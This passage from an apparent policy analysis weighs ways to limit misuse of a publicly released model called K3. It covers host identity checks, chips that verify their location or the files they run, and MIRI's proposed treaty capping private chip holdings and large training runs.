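How much a host can detect depends on what it sells. A company that charges by the token processes every request and can notice when a customer asks for help with an intrusion. A company that rents out whole servers sees little more than the payment, power consumption and network traffic. If it inspected its customers' files, it would lose the hospitals and banks that rent servers to keep their data private.

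Identity checks would deter careless criminals and give the police a name afterwards. They would miss criminals who use stolen accounts, rent from hosts in countries that don't require the checks, or run models on their own machines, such as a few Mac Studios.

A duty limited to identity checks would be a moderate burden on hosts and honest customers. Unlike the checks on downloads that the Just Security article criticises, it would leave everyone free to download the weights. Penalties for hosting a particular model would be a much bigger step. Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, but this would mostly drive ordinary customers to other models or foreign hosts, since an attacker can rent a bare server and run K3 on it whether or not the host offers the model.

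#### Chips that check where they are or what they run

Chip makers could build some of the enforcement into the hardware. The simplest version checks a chip's location. Each chip contains a secret key that nobody can read out. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server:

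300 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A chip in Beijing could not pass such a test from Singapore, about 4,500 km away. Regular tests would make large-scale smuggling harder to hide. But they would not reveal what a chip was doing, so they would not affect someone misusing K3 in a permitted country.

Checking the model itself is harder. A chip could calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights before running them and refuse any file on a list of banned models. But changing one weight out of 2.8 trillion produces a completely different fingerprint, and so does compressing the file. Banning K3 by its fingerprint would therefore stop only people who had not altered the file. Allowing chips to run only approved files would work better against attackers, but it would require every university and company to get permission for each model it fine-tuned.

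Hardware could also limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A limit of a few hundred would make it much harder to train a frontier model in secret. But K3 runs on only eight chips, and a limit low enough to prevent that would rule out most normal use of a data centre.

These measures apply only to chips that contain the mechanism, not to the millions already in data centres, Huawei's chips or the processors in desktop computers. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to switch off other people's chips. Foreign buyers would worry that the US government could do the same, and some would buy from Huawei instead.

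#### Very low limits on private chip holdings

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI, an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposed an international treaty with much lower limits. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000, which is 2% of the threshold in the November rule. Eight B300s count as 27 H100s, so the smallest B300 server that can run K3 would exceed the 16-H100 limit, as would the 32 H100s that Hyperstack used. The limit is the only measure here that would take the usual hardware for K3 out of private hands.

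The limit still would not make public models unusable. If inspectors counted speed alone, the 24 H20s with room for K3 would count as fewer than four H100s, and the four Mac Studios as about a quarter of one. Smaller models such as GLM-5.3, which four H100s could hold, would also fit easily. Sixteen H100s could distil R1 into a smaller model in about ten days. But the limit would stop a private group from running thousands of capable agents, and 16 chips would need more than three years to repeat the $1 million attack on gpt-oss that OpenAI assumed.

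The ban on large training runs would probably protect people more than the limit on holdings. K3's main training run took nearly 19 times as much compute as the treaty would allow. If every country complied, nobody could legally train another model on that scale, so public models would improve much more slowly, through better algorithms and small-scale fine-tuning.

Under the treaty, many university laboratories and small companies would have to move or give up their chips, because they own more than 16 H100s' worth. Inspectors would need to trace millions of chips that makers have already sold, including smuggled ones, and the United States and China would both have to admit the inspectors. Very few governments would accept this merely to prevent fraud or attacks on hospitals. MIRI's researchers justify the treaty by the risk that a superintelligence would kill everyone, so the case for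 it depends mainly on how likely one thinks that is.
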